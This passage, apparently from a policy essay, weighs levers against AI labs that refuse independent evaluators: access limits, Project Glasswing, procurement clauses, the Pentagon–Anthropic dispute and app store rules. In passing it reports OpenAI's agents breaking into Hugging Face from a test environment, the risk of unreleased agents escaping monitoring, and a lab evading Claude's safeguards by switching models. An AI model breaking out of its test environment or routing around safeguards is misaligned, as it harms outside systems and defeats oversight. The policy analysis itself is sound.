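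Researchers were furious, and within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to tell users when a request triggered the limits and to answer it with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Goldman (2026) collected the objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, whose private governance proposal appeared earlier, said that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its top model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while power became more concentrated.

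Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the secrecy a serious mistake but defended the refusal, arguing that a company may legitimately decline to help rivals build frontier models for reasons of safety, competition or both. A company probably may do this, but Howard's objection is still a good one, because the limits made no exception for a rival with better safeguards than Anthropic's. The secrecy also kept the limits from working as pressure, since a lab that doesn't know it is getting worse answers has no reason to change its behaviour.

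Giving rivals better help with frontier research as a reward for admitting evaluators would also lead them to develop dangerous capabilities sooner. A developer that wants to slow frontier development should therefore keep its limits on the most sensitive research for everyone, including compliant rivals, and offer those rivals ordinary engineering help or resale rights instead.

### Project Glasswing as a reward

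Selective release can reward a lab without helping it train a larger model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because people could use it for cyberattacks before software makers had fixed their products. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco and Google, so they could look for flaws in their own software.

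By June, members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, each of which had to meet entry requirements. Anthropic then released its strongest model in two forms. Everybody could use Fable 5, while vetted defenders could use Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version in September.

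Early access to Mythos is valuable, and Anthropic can attach conditions to it. So far those conditions have had little to do with how members of the early-access programme develop AI. Anthropic chose organisations that maintain important software. Google was a founding partner and later declined to sign the Paris Call, and OpenAI signed it but was not among the first members. Anthropic could also require members that train frontier models to have a current independent assessment, but that would withhold a defensive tool from some of the companies whose software most needs repair.

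In a ProMarket article on Glasswing, Singh gives several reasons to think that the group harms competition. Google can secure its browser before smaller rivals can secure theirs, and CrowdStrike gets a tool that smaller security firms lack. Members also exchange technical information privately, which could help them coordinate in other areas. Singh doubts that the danger necessarily justifies this, noting that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019 but the predicted harms did not appear.

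The comparison with GPT-2 is weak now that Glasswing's members have found thousands of serious flaws. Singh also describes a collective decision to exclude outsiders but does not show that members took part in it. The concern about private exchanges is stronger because it applies however Anthropic chose the members. Singh proposes asking the Justice Department for a business review letter that would limit what members share, how long their exclusive access lasts and how they may use the model. Anthropic could adopt all three limits without waiting for a letter. It could also publish its entry criteria and let excluded companies apply, which would answer Singh's complaint that nobody knows how it decided who counts as critical.

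### How much a holdout would lose

The value of access depends on how much the model speeds up research. In June, Anthropic reported that it had seen no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI, even after using Mythos 5 extensively inside the company. The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic based this judgment partly on how the model's test scores compared with the historical trend, a rough measure of research speed. The effect has probably grown since. By November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

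Suppose a rival's best model makes a holdout's research 1.8 times as fast as without AI, a little below the doubling that Anthropic looked for. The table shows how long a year's work with that model would take the holdout if it lost access. The speeds are guesses. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so nobody can easily withdraw these models.

| What the holdout uses | Research speed | Time needed |
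|---|---|---|
| The rival's best model | 1.8 | 12 months |
| Its own or another vendor's best model | 1.7 | 12.7 months |
| An open-weight model several months behind | 1.4 | 15.4 months |
| No AI | 1.0 | 21.6 months |

A frontier lab has a strong model of its own, so the second row is the most realistic. On these figures, refusal sets the holdout back about three weeks. Access to other vendors' models would also limit the setback. Anthropic reports that when Fable's safeguards frustrated the Chinese lab Zhipu's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model because they thought both had weaker safeguards.

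Refusing access would matter more if one lab had a private model far ahead of the rest. If that model made research five times as fast and the holdout's own model made it only twice as fast, work that would take the holdout a year with access would take two and a half years without it. But a lab with such a model would have strong reasons not to share it with any competitor, and it can't threaten to withdraw access it has never given.

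Refusing a holdout access to its models would lose Anthropic few sales, since requests for help with frontier development are a tiny part of its traffic. Retaliation could cost much more. SpaceX and Google, for example, could offer Anthropic less generous terms in their next computing contracts. Losing access would be a brief nuisance for a holdout near the frontier. A lab further behind that depends on answers from another company's models for training data would lose more, if that company could keep it out.

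### When refusal makes other people less safe

A holdout's security failures can hurt people who have never dealt with it. Criminals might steal its model, or its agents might break into someone else's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. If Mythos would have found the flaw that allowed the theft or break-in, a developer that withheld Mythos to punish the holdout would share some responsibility for the harm.

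Giving the holdout the full model has risks too. A model that finds security flaws can also exploit them, and a lab that monitors its own agents badly may also monitor someone else's model badly. The developer could instead let an independent security firm use Mythos to examine the holdout's systems. The firm would tell the holdout what to repair, without giving it the model or showing its code to a competitor. The holdout would also benefit when Glasswing's members repair software that it uses too.

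This limits what a developer can use as a reward. Early access to defensive tools is one of the few benefits that a compliant rival would value but that would not speed up its training, yet withholding those tools from a holdout puts outsiders at risk. Resale rights are a safer incentive. A holdout that loses them may have a less attractive product, but its systems will be no easier to break into.

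## Purchasing requirements of companies and governments

Customers can also press a lab, and they run little antitrust risk if each decides alone. But many companies use a lab's models through another company's software and have no contract with the lab.

### From a bank to a lab

Large companies usually start vetting a supplier with a questionnaire about its security, finances and legal record. They may require a certificate from an outside auditor so that they don't have to check every answer themselves. The contract then lets the buyer audit the supplier, and suspend or end the service if the supplier breaks the terms. A flow-down clause requires the supplier to impose these conditions on its own suppliers.

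A bank that wanted its software vendors to avoid labs without independent assessments could write the following, again with illustrative numbers:

> The vendor will tell us which AI models it uses to serve us and who developed them. Each frontier model must come from a developer with a current public report from an assessor on the agreed list. If a report lapses or the developer fails the standard, the vendor will tell us within five days, add no new uses of the model, and replace it within 120 days. If the vendor misses that deadline, we may suspend the affected service without paying for it, and after another 60 days we may end the contract. We may audit the vendor's records of the models it uses. The vendor will put the same terms in its contracts with anyone who supplies AI software for our work. It may use any model for other customers.

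Suppose the bank pays $3 million a year for software that checks loan applications, and the vendor spends $600,000 of that on a model from a lab that refuses embedded evaluators. The vendor asks the lab for a report, and the lab has none. A $600,000 customer can't make a frontier lab change its standard terms, so a flow-down clause that needed the lab's signature would fail. This clause only requires the vendor to check whether a public report exists. The vendor tests another lab's model and switches, and the holdout loses $600,000 a year.

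The bank's audit right covers the vendor's records but gives it no access to the lab. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required European banks to have strong audit rights over important technology suppliers. But even a large bank has nobody qualified to judge whether a lab's monitoring catches deceptive agents, so the clause relies on the assessor.

Losing one bank's order would matter little to the lab. In the earlier insurance example, complying would delay a model by a month, and the lab would have to lose about $2.5 billion of orders before complying became cheaper than refusing. If the lab had $40 billion of revenue and 60% of it came from businesses, customers responsible for about a tenth of its business sales would have to adopt the clause and stop buying from it.

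### The payment card standard

Card networks have used contracts to impose a security standard on millions of merchants. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their separate rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Businesses that handle card numbers must meet its 12 requirements, which include encrypting the numbers, restricting access to them and testing defences. A council founded by the five networks in 2006 maintains the standard, but each network enforces it separately.

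Visa has contracts with the banks that process shops' payments, not with most shops themselves, and the banks pass the obligations on. The largest shops need a full assessment every year, while small ones mostly fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. When a shop breaks the rules, Visa fines the bank, which recovers the money from the shop. In 2007, for example, Visa fined a bank $880,000 after thieves stole data on at least 45 million cards from the bank's client TJX, a retail chain.

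At the start of 2006, only a small minority of the largest American merchants had shown that they complied. Late that year, Visa offered banks $20 million in rewards and threatened them with fines of up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed a deadline in 2007. By the end of 2007, more than three quarters of the largest merchants had shown that they complied.

A network can also bar a company from handling its cards. In 2005, hackers got into CardSystems, a payment processor, and exposed about 40 million accounts. Visa and American Express announced within weeks that they would cut CardSystems off, and it sold itself to another company before the end of the year. An auditor had certified CardSystems under Visa's earlier security rules in 2004.

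The evidence that the standard prevents breaches is weaker than the evidence that fines lead companies to get certified. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that only 11% of those it checked between annual assessments in 2012 were still fully compliant. The share rose to 55% in 2016 and fell to 28% in 2019. Verizon also reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant when the breach happened. This is limited evidence that compliance prevents breaches, because investigators who know a breach happened will look until they find the failure that allowed it.

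Visa treated Heartland, another processor, in much the same way. Heartland passed its assessment in 2008, the year hackers stole data on roughly 130 million cards. Visa took it off the list of compliant companies in March 2009 and restored it within about two months.

Some of the checking was also poor. Sazzadur Rahaman and colleagues (2019) built a shopping website with known flaws and hired six approved scanning services to test it. None fully followed the council's guidelines, and some certified the site while serious flaws remained. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

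Another contractual rule probably did more to reduce fraud. From October 2015, American shops without chip readers generally had to bear the loss when someone paid with a counterfeit copy of a chip card. Visa reported that by 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than 80% at shops that had upgraded. Most of the fall is because chips are hard to copy, but shops bought the new terminals partly because the rule had moved the losses to them.

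Frontier AI has no equivalent of the card networks. A shop that can't take Visa or Mastercard loses a large part of its sales, whereas a lab that one bank rejects can sell to another. The banks behind the networks also paid for much of the fraud, so enforcement saved them money. A bank that demands embedded evaluators would mostly protect other people from models the bank never uses. The closest equivalents to the networks are probably the cloud marketplaces, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer models from several labs on one bill. These companies could require a current assessment for every frontier model they list, but they also invest in labs or compete with them, and most labs also sell directly to customers.

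### What companies ask AI suppliers

Companies' questionnaires for AI suppliers mostly extend the ones they already used for software. They ask whether the supplier trains on the customer's data, where it stores that data, how it tests for errors and bias, and who pays if an output infringes a copyright. The most familiar certificates are SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's security controls, and ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that Armilla's underwriters also consider, is becoming more common. Anthropic obtained it in January 2025, and Microsoft accepts it as evidence that suppliers meet the AI requirements added to its supplier programme in 2024.

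The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a more detailed list of 243 controls in 2025, with a matching questionnaire. It covers both model developers and the companies that deploy their models. A buyer could quickly add a question about embedded evaluators to a questionnaire like this.

But a lab can hold all of these certificates and still refuse independent evaluators. ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows that a company has a system for managing AI risks, but the company decides much of what that system should achieve. A bank could not tell from the certificate whether the lab's unreleased models can escape their test environment.

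Buyers do care about some kinds of risk. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to companies' use of AI, and note that some suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. They treat procurement as one of four market mechanisms that could govern AI, alongside insurance, auditing and investors' checks. They also give a formula for the value of an AI investment to a company that dislikes uncertainty:

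value = expected return − (aversion to risk × standard deviation of the return)

Suppose a bank expects to earn $10 million from a holdout's model, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the result could vary) of $4 million, and $9 million from a compliant developer's model, with a standard deviation of $3 million. The bank values each model at its expected earnings minus the standard deviation multiplied by the bank's aversion to risk. If that aversion is 0.5, the holdout's model is worth $8 million and the compliant developer's model is worth $7.5 million. At 1.5, the values are $4 million and $4.5 million, so the bank prefers the compliant developer.

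This explains why buyers ask about reliability and lawsuits but seldom about a lab's internal models. Tomei and colleagues point out that the expected return leaves out harm to others unless the buyer deliberately includes it. If the holdout's agents attacked a hospital, neither number in the bank's calculation would change unless the bank expected to lose money, perhaps because the lab's service might shut down.

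Surveys suggest that companies care more about performance than safety when choosing a model. In 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical decision-makers and found that companies chose models mainly for performance, and that only 11% had changed vendor in the past year. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which did well in the survey, so its market share figures deserve some caution. The finding about performance is easier to believe because it does not particularly favor a lab known for safety.

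### Which labs depend on business customers

Anthropic said in autumn 2025 that businesses accounted for about 80% of its revenue. OpenAI put its share at more than 40% in March 2026 and expected it to reach half by the end of the year. Other developers' shares are much lower, or hard to separate from the rest of a large company's revenue.

| Developer | Where the revenue comes from | Likely effect of buyers' conditions |
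|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 80% from businesses | Strong |
| OpenAI | More than 40% from businesses, most of the rest from consumers | Moderate to strong |
| Google | About 15% from cloud services and 73% from advertising in 2025 | Weak for the company, stronger for its cloud division |
| Meta | About 98% from advertising in 2025 | Very weak |
| xAI | Its parent SpaceX also sells launches, satellite internet and computing | Weak |

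Like cloud contracts, purchasing requirements work best on Anthropic and OpenAI, and would do little to get Google, Meta or xAI to join the Paris Call.

Advertisers probably have little leverage over Meta because it has millions of them. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest its handling of hate speech, and the company's revenue still rose 22% that quarter from a year earlier. SpaceX would miss one very large business customer, Anthropic, but Anthropic needs the computers it rents from SpaceX and can hardly threaten to stop paying for them.

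### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can set conditions in their contracts without passing a law. President Trump did so in July 2025, when he ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Under the order, if a contract ends because the vendor broke those principles, the vendor pays to remove its model.

The most forceful use of AI procurement so far was against a lab that wanted to keep its own safety restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon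 told it to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans, because it thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated surveillance with AI.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later observed that the Pentagon was treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

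Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. A formal designation followed within days. The Pentagon then told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to add the ban as a flow-down clause to all current and future contracts with defence companies.

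Customers reacted before any court had ruled. More than 100 companies contacted Anthropic to say they were worried about doing business with it, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. A buyer's public disapproval can therefore cost a lab far more than losing that buyer's contract, at least when the buyer is the American government and other companies fear the same treatment.

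The Pentagon was still slow to stop using Anthropic's products. It had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off them by early September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It had planned to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The same article relays a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was more than seven months after Hegseth's announcement, even though the Pentagon is an unusually powerful and determined buyer. A bank that began today would probably be no faster, and that is slow compared with the 6 to 12 months that worried Amodei.

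Officials said the replacements worked well. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told Vincent that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quotes the technology chief of Palantir, the defence contractor whose software had used Claude, as saying the change had no operational impact. Both men had an interest in saying so, but the migration shows that even a deeply embedded model can be replaced, which is encouraging for buyers who want to stop buying from a holdout lab.

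The government's resolve weakened when Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that the government could not easily replace. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May the government was defending the designation in court while trying to work out how to adopt Mythos against cyber threats. A month later, federal agencies were eager to use the model but had no guidance from the White House, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026).

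Anthropic kept both restrictions despite the pressure, which it could afford to do. The Pentagon got the terms it wanted by buying from other labs. A coalition of safety-minded buyers should expect a similar result with a rich holdout that has strong convictions. The buyers may be able to take their money elsewhere but not change how the holdout trains its models.

### What the courts have decided

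Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government in August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor, but found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, a ban Lin called a "secondary boycott".

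On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to exclude a company that refused these uses, because an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The military exclusion stands for now, but Lin has struck down the wider bans.

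The Pentagon's best argument is about dependence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a poor one to stop a contractor from using Claude for its payroll. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A government that wanted labs to drop evaluators or other safeguards could use the same power.

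Private buyers can learn from the Pentagon's mistakes, although the constitutional limits don't apply to them. The bank's clause leaves the vendor free to use any model for other customers, which makes it easier to justify than Hegseth's ban. The Pentagon's own rules required its intelligence office to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. A buyer should have someone other than its negotiators decide whether a lab is safe.

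Other public buyers face further limits. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders for state contracts if they did business with Burma, because it conflicted with federal sanctions. A state that used its contracts to punish labs could face a similar objection if Congress passed a conflicting AI law. In the European Union, a public buyer may set only conditions that relate to what it is buying, and may not demand a general corporate policy. A city could probably require an assessment of the model it will use, but would have more trouble requiring one for models that the lab keeps to itself, unless it could show that those models helped to build or run the product.

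### When the holdout has the better or cheaper model

A safety condition costs a buyer little if a compliant lab's model is about as good as the holdout's, but much more if the holdout's is well ahead. If a software company's programmers are 10% more productive with the holdout's model, and their salaries total $50 million a year, the condition costs the company roughly $5 million a year. Most of the benefit goes to other people, so buyers again face a collective action problem.

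An industry association could make these requirements easier to adopt by publishing a template contract clause, which each member would be free to ignore, and a list of acceptable assessors. This would save buyers the legal work and give labs one set of terms to meet. If members agreed with one another to reject a particular lab, they would lose the legal protection of deciding independently. A compliant developer can help by publishing its assessment in a form that buyers can attach to a contract and by keeping its prices close to the holdout's.

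Purchasing requirements put less pressure on developers of free open-weight models, because companies can run these models without signing a contract or paying the developer. The bank's clause could still forbid its vendors to use such a model, but the developer would lose no sales, though it might lose some influence and some of the bug reports and improvements that users contribute. This gap in the requirements' reach was modest in the business market in 2025, since Menlo Ventures estimated that open-weight models accounted for only 11% to 13% of companies' use of language models. Strict conditions on paid models could widen the gap, because a vendor that has to replace a paid model in 120 days may find a free one the easiest substitute. The clause therefore has to apply to the developers of all frontier models, including free ones.

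## App store rules

Most people who use an AI app on a phone got it from Apple's App Store or Google Play. Apple and Google can each remove an app within a day and change their store's rules without asking the labs.

### How Apple and Google review apps

Developers submit each new app and update for approval. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* tell them to give reviewers full access, including a working demo account. A developer can appeal a rejection, and one that loses its account can petition the App Review Board. Apple keeps wide discretion. It rejects anything it believes is "over the line" and warns that new kinds of app may lead to new rules at any time.

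Google's *Enforcement Process* sets out a longer scale of penalties. If Google rejects an update, the previous version stays available. If it removes an app, nobody can download it until the developer submits a version that follows the rules. A suspension also counts as a strike against the developer, which can lose its account and all its apps after several strikes. Google can also block an app only in certain regions. These penalties normally stay in force unless the developer wins an appeal. Apps that are already installed generally keep working, although users may no longer be able to buy things in them.

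An AI app is harder to review than a calculator app because the model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can change its behaviour after approval without submitting an update. Google therefore tests generative AI apps repeatedly after release, according to Aquino's *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). Aquino also advises developers to keep records of the safety prompts they have tried.

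### What the rules leave out

Apple bans pornographic content, requires apps with user-generated content to filter it and respond to complaints, and may reject an app that risks physical harm. Apple also requires apps to get users' permission before sharing their personal data with another company's AI. Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires apps to prohibit and prevent the generation of restricted content, such as material that helps people exploit children.

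All these rules concern what an app does for its users or to them. A lab could turn away every evaluator and lose control of its unreleased agents, and its chatbot would still pass review if it gave acceptable answers. Google comes closest to looking behind the app when it asks for proof that the underlying model refuses to make explicit deepfakes, but that is still a test of the model's output. To press a holdout over how it develops its models, a store would need a new rule, perhaps like this one, with illustrative numbers:

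> An app that relies on a frontier model must name the model's developer, which must have a current public report from an assessor on the agreed list. The report must also cover models the developer uses only internally. If the report lapses or the developer fails the standard, we will accept only security fixes to the app for 60 days. After that, and after any appeal, we will stop new downloads and new subscriptions. People who already have the app may keep using it. The same terms apply to our own AI apps and to any assistant we build into the phone.

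This rule would also cover other companies' apps that run on the holdout's model, so it could affect the holdout's sales to software companies as well as its own chatbot. Both stores already hold developers responsible for third-party code in their apps.

### Parler's removal and return

Google suspended Parler from its store on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol. Apple gave the company 24 hours to produce a plan for moderating violent posts, judged the answer inadequate and removed the app on 9 January, when it topped the App Store's free chart. Parler went offline only when it lost its hosting soon afterwards.

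Apple let Parler back on 17 May 2021, after Parler added stricter moderation. Parler hid posts it had labelled as hateful from the iPhone app but still let people choose to see them on its website, so Apple had changed the app more than the service behind it. Google didn't restore Parler until September 2022, although Android users could install it from Parler's own site in the meantime.

### Grok's sexualised images

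In late December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

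On 9 January, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok until Musk dealt with Grok's sexualized images, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office. The same day, X limited Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, X said Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) notes that some of the changes were easy to get round.

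Neither store removed either app, but Apple rejected an update to Grok and privately warned xAI that it could remove the app. The public learned of this threat in April, when NBC News obtained Apple's letter to the senators. According to the letter, X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not (quoted in MacTech, 2026). Apple approved a later version of Grok after xAI made more changes.

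The Grok app is better evidence than X that the threat worked, because xAI made further changes after Apple's rejection. X's changes are harder to attribute to Apple, since regulators in several countries were investigating and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok.

Apple's response was small for the scale of the harm. Grok had made most of the estimated 3 million images before the senators wrote, and people could still download the existing app while Apple reviewed the new one. Apple and Google removed Parler from their stores within days, over posts its users had written. The fear of more violence after the Capitol attack explains some of the difference. But a small social network was also much easier to remove than X and Grok, which together had about 550 million monthly users, 117 million of whom used Grok's AI features, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in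 Its IPO Filing*.

The wording of Google's rules left it some room not to act. Under its *Developer Program Policies*, apps that "do not prohibit" users from creating child abuse material are subject to immediate removal, but xAI's terms did prohibit it. Google had stronger grounds to act under its policy on AI content, which also requires prevention.

In June, Apple added a procedure much like the one it had used with Grok to its published rules. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports that if Apple finds banned content, it asks the developer to remove it and supply a plan, and may take the app down until the developer can show improvement. Publishing the procedure makes the threat more useful, because a secret warning to xAI could not deter other developers. But it did not end the risk-taking with Grok. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a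 prospectus from the same month, still described a "Spicy" image mode, and told investors that removal from the stores could materially limit the company's ability to distribute its apps.

### How much of a lab's business runs through the stores

OpenAI probably has the most to lose among the labs whose main product is a chatbot. The research firm Appfigures estimated that people spent about $2.5 billion in ChatGPT's mobile app in 2025, about a fifth of OpenAI's reported revenue of $13 billion that year. The true share is somewhat lower because the stores take a commission.

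| Developer | What it would lose if both stores removed its apps | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to a fifth of its revenue, and a major source of new users | Moderate |
| Anthropic | Part of the 20% or so of revenue that doesn't come from businesses | Weak |
| xAI | Grok and X on phones, but not SpaceX's other businesses | Weak to moderate |
| Google | Its apps on iPhones, since it would hardly remove them from its own store | Moderate |
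| Meta | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on phones, and the advertising in them | Very strong |

Cloud companies and business customers have very little leverage over Meta, but app store rules can reduce its revenue. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta estimated that this and related changes would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Still, Meta knows that Apple would be very reluctant to remove WhatsApp from people's phones to punish Meta for refusing to admit evaluators.

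A lab removed from app stores would still have its business customers and website. Apple recommends the web to developers who dislike its rules: "For everything else there is always the open Internet." The lab's assistant could also remain available inside other products, as ChatGPT might in Siri or Grok in Tesla's cars.

The stores' commissions also reduce how much a lab would lose if its apps were removed. Suppose a lab's customers pay $6 billion a year through its apps and the stores keep 20%, leaving the lab $4.8 billion. If removal ended all those payments but 60% of the customers subscribed again on the lab's website at the same price, the lab would receive $3.6 billion and lose $1.2 billion a year. If 80% did so, it would lose nothing. The lab would still find it harder to reach new customers, so the damage would grow if the ban lasted.

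### The store owners' own interests in AI

Google competes with the labs whose apps it reviews. If it removed ChatGPT, many Android users would turn to Gemini, which comes installed on their phones. Google also has little reason to use the Paris Call as its test, since it did not sign it.

Apple does not sell a frontier model, so its motives look less self-interested, but it depends on companies that do. Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT since December 2024, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini would support a new version of Siri. Google also pays Apple billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine in Safari. If Google were the holdout, Apple would risk both Siri and that income by removing Google's apps.

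In August 2025 X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over the use of ChatGPT in the iPhone. They put Apple's share of American smartphones at 65% and OpenAI's share of chatbots at 80%, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). They also alleged that Apple favoured ChatGPT over Grok when it chose which apps to promote. Apple and OpenAI replied that their deal was not exclusive. The judge let the case continue in autumn 2025 but cautioned that he had not ruled on the merits, according to Particle.news' *Judge Lets Musk’s X/xAI Antitrust Case Against Apple and OpenAI Proceed*.

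Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple on 14 September 2026 but kept those against OpenAI. The trial had been due in a period starting five weeks later (MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements*, 2025). A voluntary dismissal is not a finding for either side (Constantin's *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, 2026). The court has since refused to show OpenAI the confidential settlement because it was not relevant to the remaining claims (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

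So the public doesn't know what Apple conceded, if anything, and the case sets no precedent on how a store may treat rival chatbots. But it shows how expensive a removal could become. Apple was already defending this suit when it threatened to remove Grok in January, and xAI could have presented a removal as further proof that Apple was protecting ChatGPT. A store has less legal risk if it applies a published rule to its own partners first and decides without consulting the other store. It could still face monopolisation claims. In 2023 a jury found that Google had illegally monopolised app distribution on Android, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025.

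### Laws that open phones to other stores

The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Apple and Google to let people install apps from other sources. Japan also requires Apple to allow other stores on iPhones. Apple still checks iPhone apps from other stores, in a process it calls notarisation, but applies only some of its rules. Under its February 2026 guidelines, these checks cover the rules on physical harm and data security but not most of the rules on offensive and user-generated content. If Apple had removed Grok under its rule on user content, xAI could probably have offered the app through another store in Europe.

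Apple would have trouble extending a rule about evaluators to those stores. The Act lets it take steps that are strictly necessary to protect the phone and its operating system, and how a lab treats its unreleased models has little to do with either. The Act also requires fair and non-discriminatory terms in Apple's and Google's own stores, so Google could hardly require an assessment for ChatGPT while exempting Gemini. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over the tracking rule that had hurt Meta. It accepted the rule's aim but objected to how Apple carried it out, partly because Apple treated its own apps more leniently.

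European regulators have been slower to deal with built-in assistants. The Act covers virtual assistants, but the European Commission has never applied it to one. Constantin reports that in April 2026 the Commission saw no need to amend the Act for AI.

Android phones have long allowed apps from outside Google's store, and Parler's users could still install its app this way after Google removed it from the store in 2021. Google is now starting to require developers to register such apps to keep them installable on certified Android devices. The requirement is mainly meant to verify developers' identities. If Google later refused to register a holdout lab, most Android users would probably be unable to install the lab's app from outside the store, but regulators would probably object.

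For now, app stores are much better at handling harmful features than dangerous research. Anyone could screenshot Parler's posts or Grok's images, a reviewer could reproduce the problem, and the developer could fix it by changing the product. OpenAI's agents, however, broke into Hugging Face from a test environment that ChatGPT's users never saw. A reviewer with full access to the ChatGPT app would have found nothing wrong with it, and removing the app would not have stopped the test.

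## Hiring norms and employee pressure

A lab's researchers see test environments that are hidden from app reviewers, and they can refuse to build them. A frontier lab may employ thousands of people, but far fewer know how to keep a training run going on tens of thousands of chips or how to teach a model to act as an agent. Much of that knowledge comes from working with unpublished methods, so the lab can't replace these people quickly. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) observes that any deal the companies make, with one another or with the government, will also have to satisfy their top scientists.

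Competition for AI researchers in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Sought-after researchers can also get considerable freedom to discuss their work in public. Employers know that people this rich can afford to quit.

A hiring norm is a shared expectation about which jobs a responsible researcher will take. A researcher who follows such a norm might turn down a lab that won't admit embedded evaluators, refuse to train agents if no outsider has checked how they are monitored, or resign and say why. Turning down an offer is the safest of these, because the researcher has no job at the lab to lose. An employee who refuses an assignment can be fired, and one who speaks out after leaving may be sued over confidential information.

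### What Amodei tells recruits

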